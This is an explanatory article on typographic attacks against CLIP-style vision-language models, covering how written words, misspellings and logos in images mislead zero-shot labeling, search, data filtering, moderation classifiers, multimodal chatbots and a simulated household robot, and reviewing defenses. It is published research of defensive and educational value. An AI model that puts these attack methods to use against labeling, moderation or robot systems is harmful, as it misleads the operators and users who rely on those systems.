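# Misleading In-Image Text in CLIP-Based Search, Filtering, Labeling, Moderation and Image Generation

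## How CLIP compares images with words, and what pipelines do with the score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. Other groups have since trained many models the same way, and these are now commonly called CLIP too. Engineers use the score to label photographs, search image collections, choose training data for other models, screen uploads and steer image generators. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) lists healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation among the fields that have adopted such models. Several chatbots that accept pictures also use the image half of CLIP to process them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) names LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL as examples.

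Words in an image, for example on a shop sign, a handwritten note or a watermark, also change the score CLIP returns. The change can be large enough that an image matches a text because it contains the words rather than because it shows what they describe. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cat photo with the word "Goose" on it, which CLIP will usually label a goose. How much harm this does depends on how CLIP computes the score and what a system does with it.

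### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector of 512 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the version. The text encoder turns a short text into a vector with the same number of numbers. These vectors are called embeddings, and the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them. If the image embedding $x$ and the text embedding $y$ are each scaled to length 1, the score is their dot product, $x \cdot y$.

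A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but real scores fall in a narrow range. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) scored pairs from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. Images without detectable text averaged about 0.32 and images with text about 0.34. LAION's builders had already dropped pairs below 0.28, which raises both averages. Differences of a few hundredths therefore matter a lot.

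The encoders learn which images and texts match from web data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. Nobody labeled the images, so the text found with each one served as its description.

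Their first attempt trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned slowly. They then set an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of captions, work out which caption belongs to which image. This is contrastive training. With a batch of $N$ pairs, the two encoders produce $N \times N$ scores, of which $N$ belong to real pairs and the rest to wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each training step set 32,768 real pairs against more than a billion wrong pairings. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that training drives down, the loss, in this form:

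$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The cosines fall in a narrow range, so the scaling factor $t$ multiplies them to spread out the probabilities. Training adjusts $t$ along with the model's other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

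A little algebra shows what the loss responds to. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with caption $j$. The first term for image $i$ then equals

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-t\,(s_{ii}-s_{ij})}\Big)$$

The image-to-text loss depends only on the margins $s_{ii}-s_{ij}$, which measure how much higher the right caption scores than each wrong one. The source of a margin doesn't affect the loss.

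Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP models, which belong to the same family as CLIP, replace this competition with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-text combination. The score is still a cosine, and a higher score on a real pair still lowers the loss.

### Why training rewards reading

Suppose a book cover's caption gives the title. Many other captions in the batch may mention books, but hardly any will contain that title. If the image encoder maps the printed title close to the title's text embedding, the score of the real pair rises while the scores with the other captions stay about the same. At a scaling factor of 100, a gain of 0.05 shrinks the contribution of every wrong caption by a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148. Recognizing letters is an easy way to get that gain. Radford and colleagues altered the training images only by taking a random square crop of each, so any lettering inside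 the crop stayed readable and kept its normal orientation.

The reward depends on the word being in both the image and the caption, because a word that appears only in the image doesn't help pick out the right caption. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this under controlled conditions in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They took two standard sets of photographs with five captions each, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and gave each photograph a unique number. They pasted the number across the top of the image in handwritten digits and added it to the end of the captions. Then they fine-tuned CLIP on the result and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

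Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present at test time, but without them VSE++'s performance fell to roughly zero and CLIP's fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MS-COCO, CLIP fine-tuned on the ordinary data ranked a correct caption first for 63.8% of images, compared with 13.6% when it was fine-tuned with the numbers and tested without them. On Flickr30k, the corresponding figures were 86.9% and 57.2%.

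In the control conditions, CLIP's performance did not drop when the digits appeared only in the images or only in the captions, so the damage did not come merely from covering part of the picture. Performance also held when every pair carried the same number, since a mark that all pairs share cannot tell them apart. The damage grew as the numbers became more distinctive. The set-up was extreme because every pair had a perfect identifier, whereas web captions only sometimes repeat the words in their images. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but not how strong it was in OpenAI's own training run.

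CLIP's test results show that it learned to read text in images. Radford and colleagues noticed this ability early in development and saw it improve over the project. Without any training for the task, the finished model recognized 90.0% of the words in a set of words cropped from photographs. Its accuracy was only 51.0% on house numbers from street photographs and 88.4% on handwritten digits, where a very simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. CLIP did best with digitally rendered words. This may be because web captions repeat titles and banners more often than house numbers, but Radford and colleagues did not test that explanation.

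*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) then showed that people can exploit this ability with a typographic attack, which places words in an image so that the model responds to them instead of the depicted content. OpenAI reported that photographs of handwriting are often enough, so an attacker may need only pen and paper.

The name suggests an adversary, but the mechanism works the same way when a word is in the picture by accident.

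### Five operations on the score

Most users of these systems never see a CLIP score. Software acts on the score, or on an embedding used to compute it, in one of five ways.

In zero-shot labeling, the operator writes each candidate label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the system picks the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. The model needs no training on those labels. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images. Only the order of the scores matters, and the model always picks a label from the list. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with only two labels to test for typographic attacks. Its photographs show an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next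 to the word "taxi", and the test checks whether the image scores higher with the object's name or with the word on the note.

A system can use the score to rank a collection of images. The operator computes all the image embeddings in advance, so a search query needs only one new text embedding. The system then returns the images in order of score. An image's position depends on how its score compares with the other images' scores for the same query.

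A threshold instead compares the score with a fixed number. The main example is CLIP-score filtering of training data, which keeps image-text pairs that score above the cutoff and discards the rest. The outcome depends on the absolute size of the score, which the standard loss doesn't train directly because that loss depends only on differences between scores.

The fourth operation does not use the text encoder. An engineer trains a small classifier on labeled examples, using the image embedding or the output of the layer just before it as input. Many moderation classifiers, which decide whether an image is unsafe or hateful, have this design. Engineers use it because CLIP's image features are very good. Radford and colleagues compared models on 27 datasets, and simple classifiers on the best CLIP model's features matched or beat the strongest competitor on 21 of them.

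The last operation uses the score's gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. A program can calculate the gradient because the score is a smooth function of the pixels. CLIP guidance generates pictures by repeatedly calculating the gradient of the image's score with the prompt and changing the image a little in the direction that raises the score.

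### The dog and the word "pizza"

One example can illustrate all five operations. Its scores are invented but realistic in size. It is based on OpenAI's 2021 demonstrations, in which, The Decoder reported, the word "pizza" in a picture of a dog led CLIP to classify the dog as a pizza.

| Image | Score with "dog" | Score with "pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| The same photo with "pizza" written on it | 0.24 | 0.29 |
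| Photo of a real pizza | not needed | 0.27 |

Start with labeling, with "dog" and "pizza" as the two candidates. The clean photo leads by 0.09 for "dog". Multiplied by a scaling factor of 100, the lead becomes 9, and the odds are $e^{9}$, about 8,100 to 1 in favor of "dog". With the word on the photo, "pizza" leads by 0.05. The odds are now $e^{5}$, about 148 to 1 the other way:

$$p(\text{pizza}) = \frac{e^{29}}{e^{29}+e^{24}} \approx 0.993$$

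The label changes, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of about 99%. The image's score with "dog" has dropped only from 0.26 to 0.24, but the wrong label now scores 0.05 higher than "dog", and the scaling factor turns that gap into near certainty. An operator who sends only low-confidence labels to a human reviewer would miss this error.

In a search for "pizza", the clean dog photo scores 0.17 and ranks far down the list. The altered photo scores 0.29 and outranks the photo of a real pizza, which scores 0.27. The change also affects a search for "dog", though less visibly. The photo's score drops from 0.26 to 0.24, which could put it behind other dog photos or off the first page.

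Suppose a filter keeps image-caption pairs that score at least 0.28. The altered photo with the caption "pizza" passes at 0.29, while the clean photo with the same caption fails at 0.17. The filter also rejects two correct captions in the table, "dog" for the clean dog photo (0.26) and "pizza" for the real pizza photo (0.27). It keeps only one pair in the example, and that pair's caption names something the photo does not show.

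The table can't show what a trained classifier would do, because it only compares the image with two texts, while the classifier uses directions of its own. A simple classifier learns $w$ and $b$ from training examples, computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the image embedding $x$, and decides by the sign. The written word moves the embedding from $x$ to $x'$, so the output changes by $w \cdot (x'-x)$. If the classifier separates food from other subjects, its decision could well change, because the word moves the image toward the pizzas, but if it separates indoor from outdoor scenes, the output might barely change.

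There is good evidence that classifiers trained on CLIP's image features can use text written in an image. Hufe and colleagues wrote wrong class names onto images from 100 ImageNet categories and trained linear classifiers to recover the written name from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Accuracy was above 99% for every model they tested. Radford and colleagues rendered sentences from film reviews as images containing only text, and a linear classifier on CLIP's features told positive from negative reviews 80.5% of the time. In moderation, added text may let harmful content pass or cause a harmless picture to be flagged.

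Gradient-following can add text to an image without anyone writing it. Suppose a program starts from the clean dog photo and tries to raise its score with the prompt "pizza". It can add crust and melted cheese, or it can draw the letters, which in the example adds 0.12 to the score, enough to beat a photograph of a real pizza. At each step the program makes whichever pixel changes raise the score fastest, so strokes of lettering can appear in the image alongside the food or instead of it.

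### Misleading, irrelevant and informative text

The word on the dog photo is misleading text because it names something that the image does not show and that the system is considering as an answer. Most text in photographs is not misleading in this way. Lin and colleagues show a bag with the name "EMILY" on it and a picture with a watermark, where the text is irrelevant to what the picture is about. Irrelevant text can still pull the image's embedding away from the caption's, and some images in their data scored higher with their captions after the researchers painted the text out.

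Text can also be informative. Lin and colleagues point to slogans and brand logos, where the lettering conveys much of the image's meaning. Road signs are an even clearer example. Westerhoff and colleagues wrote "No left turn", among other phrases, on sticky notes as an attack, but a system that ignored those words on an actual sign would miss the main information in the picture.

The same word can be misleading, irrelevant or useful, depending on the question. On the dog photo, "pizza" is misleading if it is among the candidate labels. If the choice is between "dog" and "cat", it is irrelevant and lowers the score by a couple of hundredths. For someone searching for handwritten notes about dinner, it is the most useful part of the image. A tool that finds text in images therefore cannot determine from the image alone which text to remove, and a model that can no longer read text loses the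 useful words along with the harmful ones. Hufe and colleagues, who built such models, recommend them for safety-critical uses in which the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

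## Zero-shot labeling of images that carry wrong words

Zero-shot labeling picks labels for an image from a list written in advance. A photo tagger may compare each picture with thousands of tags and attach the few that score highest. Software for a shop's catalog uses shorter lists, such as one for color and another for material. A team that needs training labels for another model can score unlabeled images against its class names and keep the labels that get a high probability. The right label can lose only to another label on the list, so how much harm a misleading word in the image can cause depends on the other labels on the list.

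### How the candidate list decides the outcome

As before, $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of an image without and with the word on it. The correct label $o$ has the text embedding $y_o$, and some other candidate $c$ has $y_c$. With the word in the picture, $c$ outscores $o$ when

$$(x'-x)\cdot(y_c-y_o) \;>\; x\cdot(y_o-y_c)$$

The left-hand side is how far the word raises $c$ relative to $o$. The right-hand side is the correct label's lead on the clean image. For the invented dog photo, the word raised $c$ relative to $o$ by 0.14, which exceeded the lead of 0.09, so the label changed.

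A word written in an image usually raises a candidate label's score most when the label is that same word. Labels with a related meaning or similar spelling get a smaller increase. A dog photo with the word "pizza" on it will probably keep its label if all the candidates are animals, but it might not if "food" is on the list. Long lists are more likely to be affected than short ones because they are more likely to include a word printed in the image. Even a short list can cause errors if its labels often appear in print, as a catalog's color names do in slogans and brand names.

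A wrong word is more likely to mislead CLIP if it names something the image already resembles, because that label starts with a higher score and needs a smaller increase to overtake the correct one. Similarity computed with CLIP also helps predict which words will mislead InstructBLIP, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. Someone attacking many images at once can succeed more often by reusing the few most effective words, but the repetition makes the pattern easier to notice.

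Liu and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to add the name of a different category to each, in a style that suited the scene. Five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B then labeled the images, choosing from all 100 names. They chose the written name for 31% to 37% of the images, compared with 1% expected from random guessing, and named the object correctly for 58% on average. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 81.5% for the same five models on clean ImageNet photographs, although these were not the same pictures.

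### Ninety-nine models on SCAM

SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs of objects with sticky notes, is the broadest test of this kind. It covers 660 different objects and 206 different words or phrases. One of the two candidate labels is always the written word, which makes the list as hard as possible for the model. But the words are unrelated to the objects, so a resemblance between them can't add to the confusion. Westerhoff and colleagues embedded each candidate in 32 phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of a clock", and averaged the results. They tested every model on three versions of each scene: the original photograph, a copy with the note painted over in its own color to hide the word, and a copy with the word added back digitally in a standard font.

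Across 99 models, accuracy averaged 26 percentage points lower on the photographs than on the copies with the notes painted over. The notes barely affected 13 models trained on small collections, and without those models the average drop is about 30 points. Some of the 13 were only about 74% accurate even on the painted-over copies, where guessing would give 50%, so the notes probably had little effect because these models had learned little about letters or anything else.

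Training data made a large difference. The models in the table below all use the same image encoder design, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (ViT) that cuts the image into square patches 16 pixels wide. CommonPool is a large, lightly processed collection of captioned web images, and WebLI is Google's own web collection. The figures come from Westerhoff and colleagues.

| Training data | Note painted over | Handwritten word | Digital word |
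|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| WebLI (SigLIP) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

These models score nearly the same on the painted-over copies, so an operator who tests only on clean photographs would have no warning that some are easily misled by text. OpenAI's original models did worst on the handwritten notes. Eight of the nine scored below 50%, which means they chose the word over the object more often than not. Every other model in the list scored at least 57%.

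The unfiltered CommonPool model may have done well simply because less training left it worse at reading text in images. It processed about one billion image-text pairs during training, compared with 34 billion for the LAION-2B model. The two CommonPool rows are a fairer comparison, because those models trained for equally long and differ in how their builders selected the data.

SigLIP models held up better than most CLIP models, and those trained on WebLI scored between 81% and 90% on the handwritten notes. SigLIP's yes-or-no training loss may be part of the reason, but the training data also differ. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two SigLIP and two CLIP models with the same listed training data, and the SigLIP models averaged 75.8% against 69.0% for CLIP. Nearly all of that gap comes from the larger pair (73.9% against 61.4%), while the smaller pair differed by one point, so this is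 weak evidence that the loss helps. OpenAI's vision transformers also did better than its ResNets, an older type of image network, averaging 43.6% against 35.8%.

Resolution covers both how many pixels the model receives and how finely it divides them into patches. More pixels had no consistent effect. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.4% to 85.7% as the image width rose from 224 to 512 pixels, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% between 224 and 336. Smaller patches mostly made models easier to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues list six training sets that were each used to train both a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16, and on five of them the model with smaller patches did 5 to 21 points worse. A likely explanation is that smaller patches preserve more of each letter's shape. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture.

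Westerhoff and colleagues found no relation between a model's total size and its accuracy on SCAM, so choosing a larger model is not a remedy. They did not test newer encoders such as Google's SigLIP 2 or Meta's Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2. The 2026 measurements by Liu and colleagues also used older LAION-2B models. SCAM's results are therefore weak evidence about whether the newer encoders are safe or as vulnerable as OpenAI's first models. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) uses a written instruction to tell the image encoder whether to represent the object or the lettering. Instructions to ignore text improved the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a sticker naming the wrong class.

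### Photographed and digital words

Most studies add words to images by computer, which is much easier than photographing them. SCAM's matched versions show that this makes the drop in accuracy larger. The drop averaged 36 points with digital words, 10 points more than with handwriting. Much of the difference probably comes from using a clean font instead of varied handwriting.

Westerhoff and colleagues also checked whether handwritten and digital words misled models in the same scenes, using models that scored above 90% on the painted-over copies. On average, a model followed the handwritten word in 359 scenes, and in 341 of these it also followed the digital word. In another 154 scenes, it followed only the digital word. Testing with digital text will therefore reveal nearly all the failures that handwriting would cause, but it will overstate how often they happen.

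### Chatbots as labelers

Many teams now label images with chatbots that accept them as input. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of these chatbots the same two candidate labels as a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o scored 3 points lower on the photographs than on the painted-over copies, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8 points lower. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model, dropped 39 points. Its image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, was one of the weakest models in the comparison. The drop was only 14 points when the same encoder was attached to a 34-billion-parameter language model. All of these chatbots date from 2025 or earlier.

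Two simple repairs failed. Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA with an image encoder that had lost only 25 points on SCAM when tested alone. The new chatbot scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, compared with 54.7% for the original, and also did worse on the painted-over copies. They tried only one small language model and did not tune the training, so the idea could still work, but a robust encoder does not guarantee that the system built around it will be robust.

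### Misspellings, related words and logos

SCAM and the 100-category test both use words that exactly match a candidate label, and an operator can look for those by comparing the text in each image with the list of candidates. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, tested text that doesn't match and graphics that contain no text. They extracted about 87,000 pieces of lettering and graphics from CC12M, a public collection of 12 million captioned web images, and removed any text that spelled out a class name. Then they pasted the remaining items onto a few images from other classes and kept the items that most often changed the label to a chosen target.

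The most effective texts included misspellings of the target label, words that sound like it and character strings that look like it. Among logos containing text, the successful ones often had a word related to the label inside an unrelated brand name. Logos without text worked through color or loose association. The encoder evidently does not need a correctly spelled word, so a list of forbidden words will miss much of what can shift a label. In an example the paper cites from earlier work, image models trained on or tested with ImageNet associate a watermark in Chinese characters with the class "carton", even though the watermark does not contain the label.

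A pasted item might change the label just by covering something important. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area of each image with a blank patch and kept only the images that the model still labeled correctly. They then replaced the patch with the item and counted how often the model gave the target label. The test images were separate from those used in the search. The blank-patch check is a stricter control than most typographic tests have, but it also removes every image that the model would have gotten wrong anyway, so the success rates can't be compared directly with SCAM's drops in accuracy.

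The tasks were to label a person's gender, age group or smile, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. Attack success rates reached 90% with items about a tenth of the size of the image. Text worked best, followed by logos with text and then logos without text. Combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. In the country task, the attack exploits a useful cue, since the language on a street sign often identifies the country.

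These figures describe the most effective items found in a large search. An ordinary logo on a shirt would probably have much less effect, and the study does not estimate how often such accidental mislabeling happens. It does show that attackers can succeed by submitting images and seeing the labels, without access to a model's internal workings. Sometimes they don't even need to query the target model, since items found with one model retained up to 90% effectiveness on another. Transfer to SigLIP was weakest but still substantial.

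OpenAI's CLIP was again the easiest model to mislead, with SigLIP and LLaVA moderately harder. Models trained on DataComp, a collection curated for quality, did only slightly better than models trained on LAION-400M. Qraitem and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable to text, which seems to contradict SCAM. But in the three models they compared, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the patches get smaller as the network grows. On SCAM, the LAION-2B versions of these models also get worse in that order, from 74.7% to 69.2% to 62.5%, but ViT-bigG/14, a far larger model with 14-pixel patches, scored 70.9%. Patch size may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of model size.

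One remedy adds the words found in an image to every candidate label. If a detector finds the word "cat" in a picture, "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". The written word should then raise every label's score by a similar amount and largely cancel out. For logos, Qraitem and colleagues inserted a description from a captioning model, which lowered attack success rates by up to 15% relative to the standard prompts. Text attacks were still the most effective, and logos without text lost the least of their effect. Defense-Prefix learns a token to place before every label, and Dyslexify suppresses the parts of the image encoder that pass on lettering. Both recover more accuracy on images with matching words than adding the words to the labels does.

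### When wrong labels are used again

Zero-shot labels are often used to train a new model, which can then learn the labeling mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples, but mistakes caused by in-image text follow a pattern that the new model can pick up, such as images with "pizza" written on them being repeatedly labeled "pizza". Keeping only confident labels is a weak safeguard, because Qraitem and colleagues found that the text and logos they tested also raised the labeling model's confidence in the wrong class.

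The nearest measurement of how machine-made labels affect the models trained on them comes from the CommonPool models in SCAM. Their builders used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which itself scored only 40% on the handwritten notes, to decide which image-text pairs to keep. The ViT-B/16 trained on the filtered pairs scored 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for the one trained on the unfiltered pool. The gap was almost the same for ViT-L/14 models trained on a bigger pool, which scored 57.6% with filtering and 74.7% without. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that selection by CLIP score "appears to propagate susceptibility". Machine-made labels could have a stronger effect, which this comparison does not measure, because a labeling system can add the visible word even when the original caption did not contain it, while a filter only chooses among existing captions.

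A stored label can also cause errors without any further training. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that finds an object, picks it up and carries it to a given place. They let CLIP overrule the robot's object detector whenever CLIP's score passed a threshold, and placed stickers with the name of the requested object around the rooms. Once CLIP had given that name to the wrong object, the robot's software saved the label in a three-dimensional map and relied on it for the rest of the task, even after the sticker was out of view. In 59 of 1,199 runs, the researchers could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker rather than to the robot's ordinary mistakes. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of those 59 runs, and in some the robot delivered the wrong object. The researchers had added CLIP to the system themselves, because the original detector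 does not respond to written words in this way.

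## Image search when the query word is written in a picture

An image search engine compares one text with many images, whereas a labeling system compares one image with many texts. In search, an image can therefore rank above others because the query word is written in it, which is the query-word shortcut. For example, a search for "cat" may return a poster that reads "CAT" ahead of photographs of cats. Whether that result is wrong depends on what the user wanted.

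### From a photo library to a ranked list

The engine embeds its images in advance and stores the embeddings $x_i$ in a database. For a query with embedding $y$, it lists the images in order of their scores $x_i \cdot y$.

Immich, an open-source photo manager that people run on their own servers, works this way. Its *Searching* documentation page lists dozens of CLIP and SigLIP models that an administrator can choose from, though changing the model means embedding the whole library again. The page also compares how often each model finds the right picture for a caption in standard test sets. For English, the best SigLIP 2 models reach about 86% and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 about 70%. These figures don't measure how a model would rank a poster that spells out the query.

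A few images that spell the query can make search results much less useful, because people look mainly at the first results. Suppose a library holds 500 photos of cats and 20 posters with the word "cat", and every poster scores higher than every photo. The first page of 20 results then contains no photos of cats, even though the posters make up less than 4% of the matching images.

### Why the poster can win

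The clearest documented case comes from PicCollage, a photo-collage software company whose engineers tried using CLIP to search their own content in 2021. *Distillation of CLIP model and other experiments* reports that a search for "cat" returned both pictures of cats and images containing the word, and that the images with the word tended to score higher. In a small demonstration, even a picture of the misspelling "Gat" outscored a picture of a cat. The engineers did not report how often this happened across their collection.

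In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) measured how well CLIP matches typed words to pictures of those words. They made about 20,000 pictures, each showing a single English word on a white background, and used each word as a text query. CLIP ranked the matching picture first for 91.5% of the words. It did the same for 79.2% of random letter strings, so the match does not require a meaningful word.

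They also wrote random words on ImageNet photographs. For 62.6% of these images, the word written on the photograph was the closest match among about 20,000 typed words. Choosing from only 1,000 names, the same model correctly named the object in 56.7% of the clean photographs and 33.0% of those with words written on them.

The pictures of words were much less similar to pictures of the things they name. Using only its image encoder, CLIP correctly matched a photograph with a picture of its written label for 15.6% of scenes and 10.6% of ImageNet objects, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% by chance. This suggests that a "CAT" poster ranks high mostly because its embedding is close to that of the typed word, and only to a small extent because CLIP represents it like a photograph of a cat.

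A poster of the word "cat" may also rank above a photograph of a cat because the poster contains little else. The photograph usually includes things the one-word query doesn't mention, such as a sofa, a floor and a window, and its embedding has to represent them all. Training also encourages CLIP to give high scores to images that contain the query's words. Lin and colleagues found that the 5% of LAION-2B pairs with the highest CLIP scores were the ones most dominated by text appearing in both image and caption.

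Searching with an example image instead of a typed query does not avoid the problem. Materzyńska and colleagues tested this by using photographs with a word added as queries. Among pictures of words, the search returned the plain picture of the added word 98.9% of the time. Among photographs, it returned the original photograph 90.0% of the time. The embedding therefore carried both the scene and the lettering, and a "find similar images" function could match images on either.

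### What the user may have wanted

Someone who types the title of a novel probably wants the cover, and someone who types "bakery" may be happy with a shop sign, since the sign usually hangs on a bakery. A search for "passport" is harder to interpret because the user may want a photo of the passport or a screenshot of a message about renewing it. *StacMR* (2020) gives examples in which words in a scene help identify which of many similar images a caption describes.

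CLIP can also make the reverse mistake. In *Focus, Distinguish, and Prompt*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP could return a picture of a house when they wanted images containing the word "house". A one-word query does not specify whether the user wants the written word or the object.

PicCollage's engineers built an adjustable setting. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to tell images with text from images without it, and took its weights as a direction $b$ that stands for "contains text". They then added a multiple of $b$ to the query, so that the score became

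$$x_i \cdot (y + s\,b) = x_i \cdot y + s\,(x_i \cdot b)$$

A negative $s$ lowers the scores of images with text, and a positive $s$ raises them. In searches for "beach" and "halloween", images with text became more common in the top ten as $s$ rose from −2 to 2. The method changes the query, so the stored embeddings can stay as they are.

The engineers also tried adding $b$ to the images and found it much less effective. Because $(x_i + s\,b) \cdot y = x_i \cdot y + s\,(b \cdot y)$, this changes every image's score by the same amount, $s\,(b \cdot y)$. The order can change only when the engine rescales the altered vectors to length 1.

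A negative $s$ penalizes text in general, not just text that repeats the query. A photo of carved pumpkins with a greeting printed across it would rank lower in a search for "halloween", along with the posters.

### Searching for written words on purpose

Some users want only images that contain the query word, for example on a sign or a package. Finding every such image in a collection is called scene-text retrieval. Earlier systems located the text in each image, then read it or compared it with the query. Zeng and colleagues tested whether CLIP could retrieve the images without those steps.

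One of their tests, IIIT-STR, has 10,000 images and 50 query words. The measure is mean average precision, which reaches 100% only if all the correct images come before all the others for every query. CLIP-RN50, OpenAI's smallest ResNet model, scored 52.9% with no training for the task. It beat two systems built for the task, which scored 42.7% and 46.3%, but the best earlier system scored 77.4%.

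Zeng and colleagues then adapted CLIP with a method called FDP, using about 5,000 training images. FDP directs the image encoder's attention to areas with text and learns separate query phrasings for content words like "coffee" and function words like "with". It raised CLIP-RN50's score to 81.8%. The best single-pass version scored 89.5%, but it used the larger RN50x16 model, which scored 53.0% before adaptation.

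Most of the improvement came from larger input images. CLIP-RN50 normally receives 224 × 224 pixels, so a word 200 pixels wide in a 3,000-pixel-square photo shrinks to about 15 pixels. Enlarging the input to 640 pixels and training the model to use it raised the score to 75.7%, accounting for 23 of the 29 points gained. The query-word shortcut should therefore be strongest for posters, book covers and other images with big lettering, and weak for a distant street sign.

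*CLIP is Almost All You Need*, a follow-up presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, reached similar or better accuracy while training far fewer parameters. Its largest standard version scored 89.5% on IIIT-STR and averaged 89.3% over three test sets, compared with 86.1% for the largest FDP model, and it processed images about three times as fast. It still failed on tiny or nearly vertical text and did worse on non-Latin scripts. It also found "institute" much more reliably than "technology", although both words appeared in the phrase "Indian Institute of Technology".

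The follow-up also tested models with no extra training. A SigLIP ViT-B/16 with 512-pixel input scored 78.8% on IIIT-STR, slightly above the best system before FDP. The same kind of model also did better than most on SCAM's sticky-note photographs. A model can be good at finding written words and still be fairly hard to mislead with them, because SCAM makes the word compete with the object, whereas scene-text retrieval only requires the embedding to retain enough information about the word to match it to the query.

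CLIP is much weaker on pages full of text. *Any Information Is Just Worth One Single Screenshot* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested searches for screenshots of news stories, research papers, product pages and similar material. OpenAI's large CLIP model ranked the right screenshot first for 18.9% of queries, and SigLIP for 38.3%. Reading the text with OCR and running an ordinary keyword search gave 40.7%. The best model in the comparison, which uses a larger vision-language model trained on screenshots, reached 69.6%.

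### Writing product titles on product photos

An online shop can use the shortcut to its advantage. Jenq and Shen (2025), in *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, wrote each product's title across its photo before computing the embedding. Shoppers never see the lettering because the system adds it only to the copy it embeds. A workshop published the work in 2026 as *Enhancing Multimodal Product Retrieval in E-Commerce by Reversing Typographic Attacks*.

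The data came from a large e-commerce platform and covered sneakers, handbags and basketball trading cards, with between 48,000 and 401,000 products in each group. Each query was a photo with a title, and human annotators had identified the one matching product. Jenq and Shen wrote titles on both the query and product photos, in black letters as large as would fit. If the listing's text was too long, a language model first condensed it to title length.

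The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right product came first. In the last two columns, the system added the title's text embedding to the image embedding.

| Model and product | Plain photo | Title written on photo | Plain photo plus title embedding | Written title plus title embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sneakers | 21.9 | 27.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIP, handbags | 4.5 | 8.1 | 22.9 | 25.2 |
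| CLIP, trading cards | 16.2 | 20.9 | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| SigLIP, sneakers | 45.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP, handbags | 12.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 33.2 |
| SigLIP, trading cards | 55.9 | 67.6 | 83.5 | 86.2 |

The large gain from the first column to the second, especially for SigLIP on sneakers, comes mostly from the titles themselves, which a shop that has them can embed as text. Also writing them on the photos added roughly 2 to 5 points over embedding them as text alone. The gains were less consistent when Jenq and Shen counted a match anywhere in the top three, and in two cases accuracy fell slightly.

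SigLIP 2 behaved differently. Adding the title's text embedding made its results worse for handbags and trading cards, and it did best with the written title alone. Jenq and Shen suspect its newer training methods are the cause but have no firm evidence.

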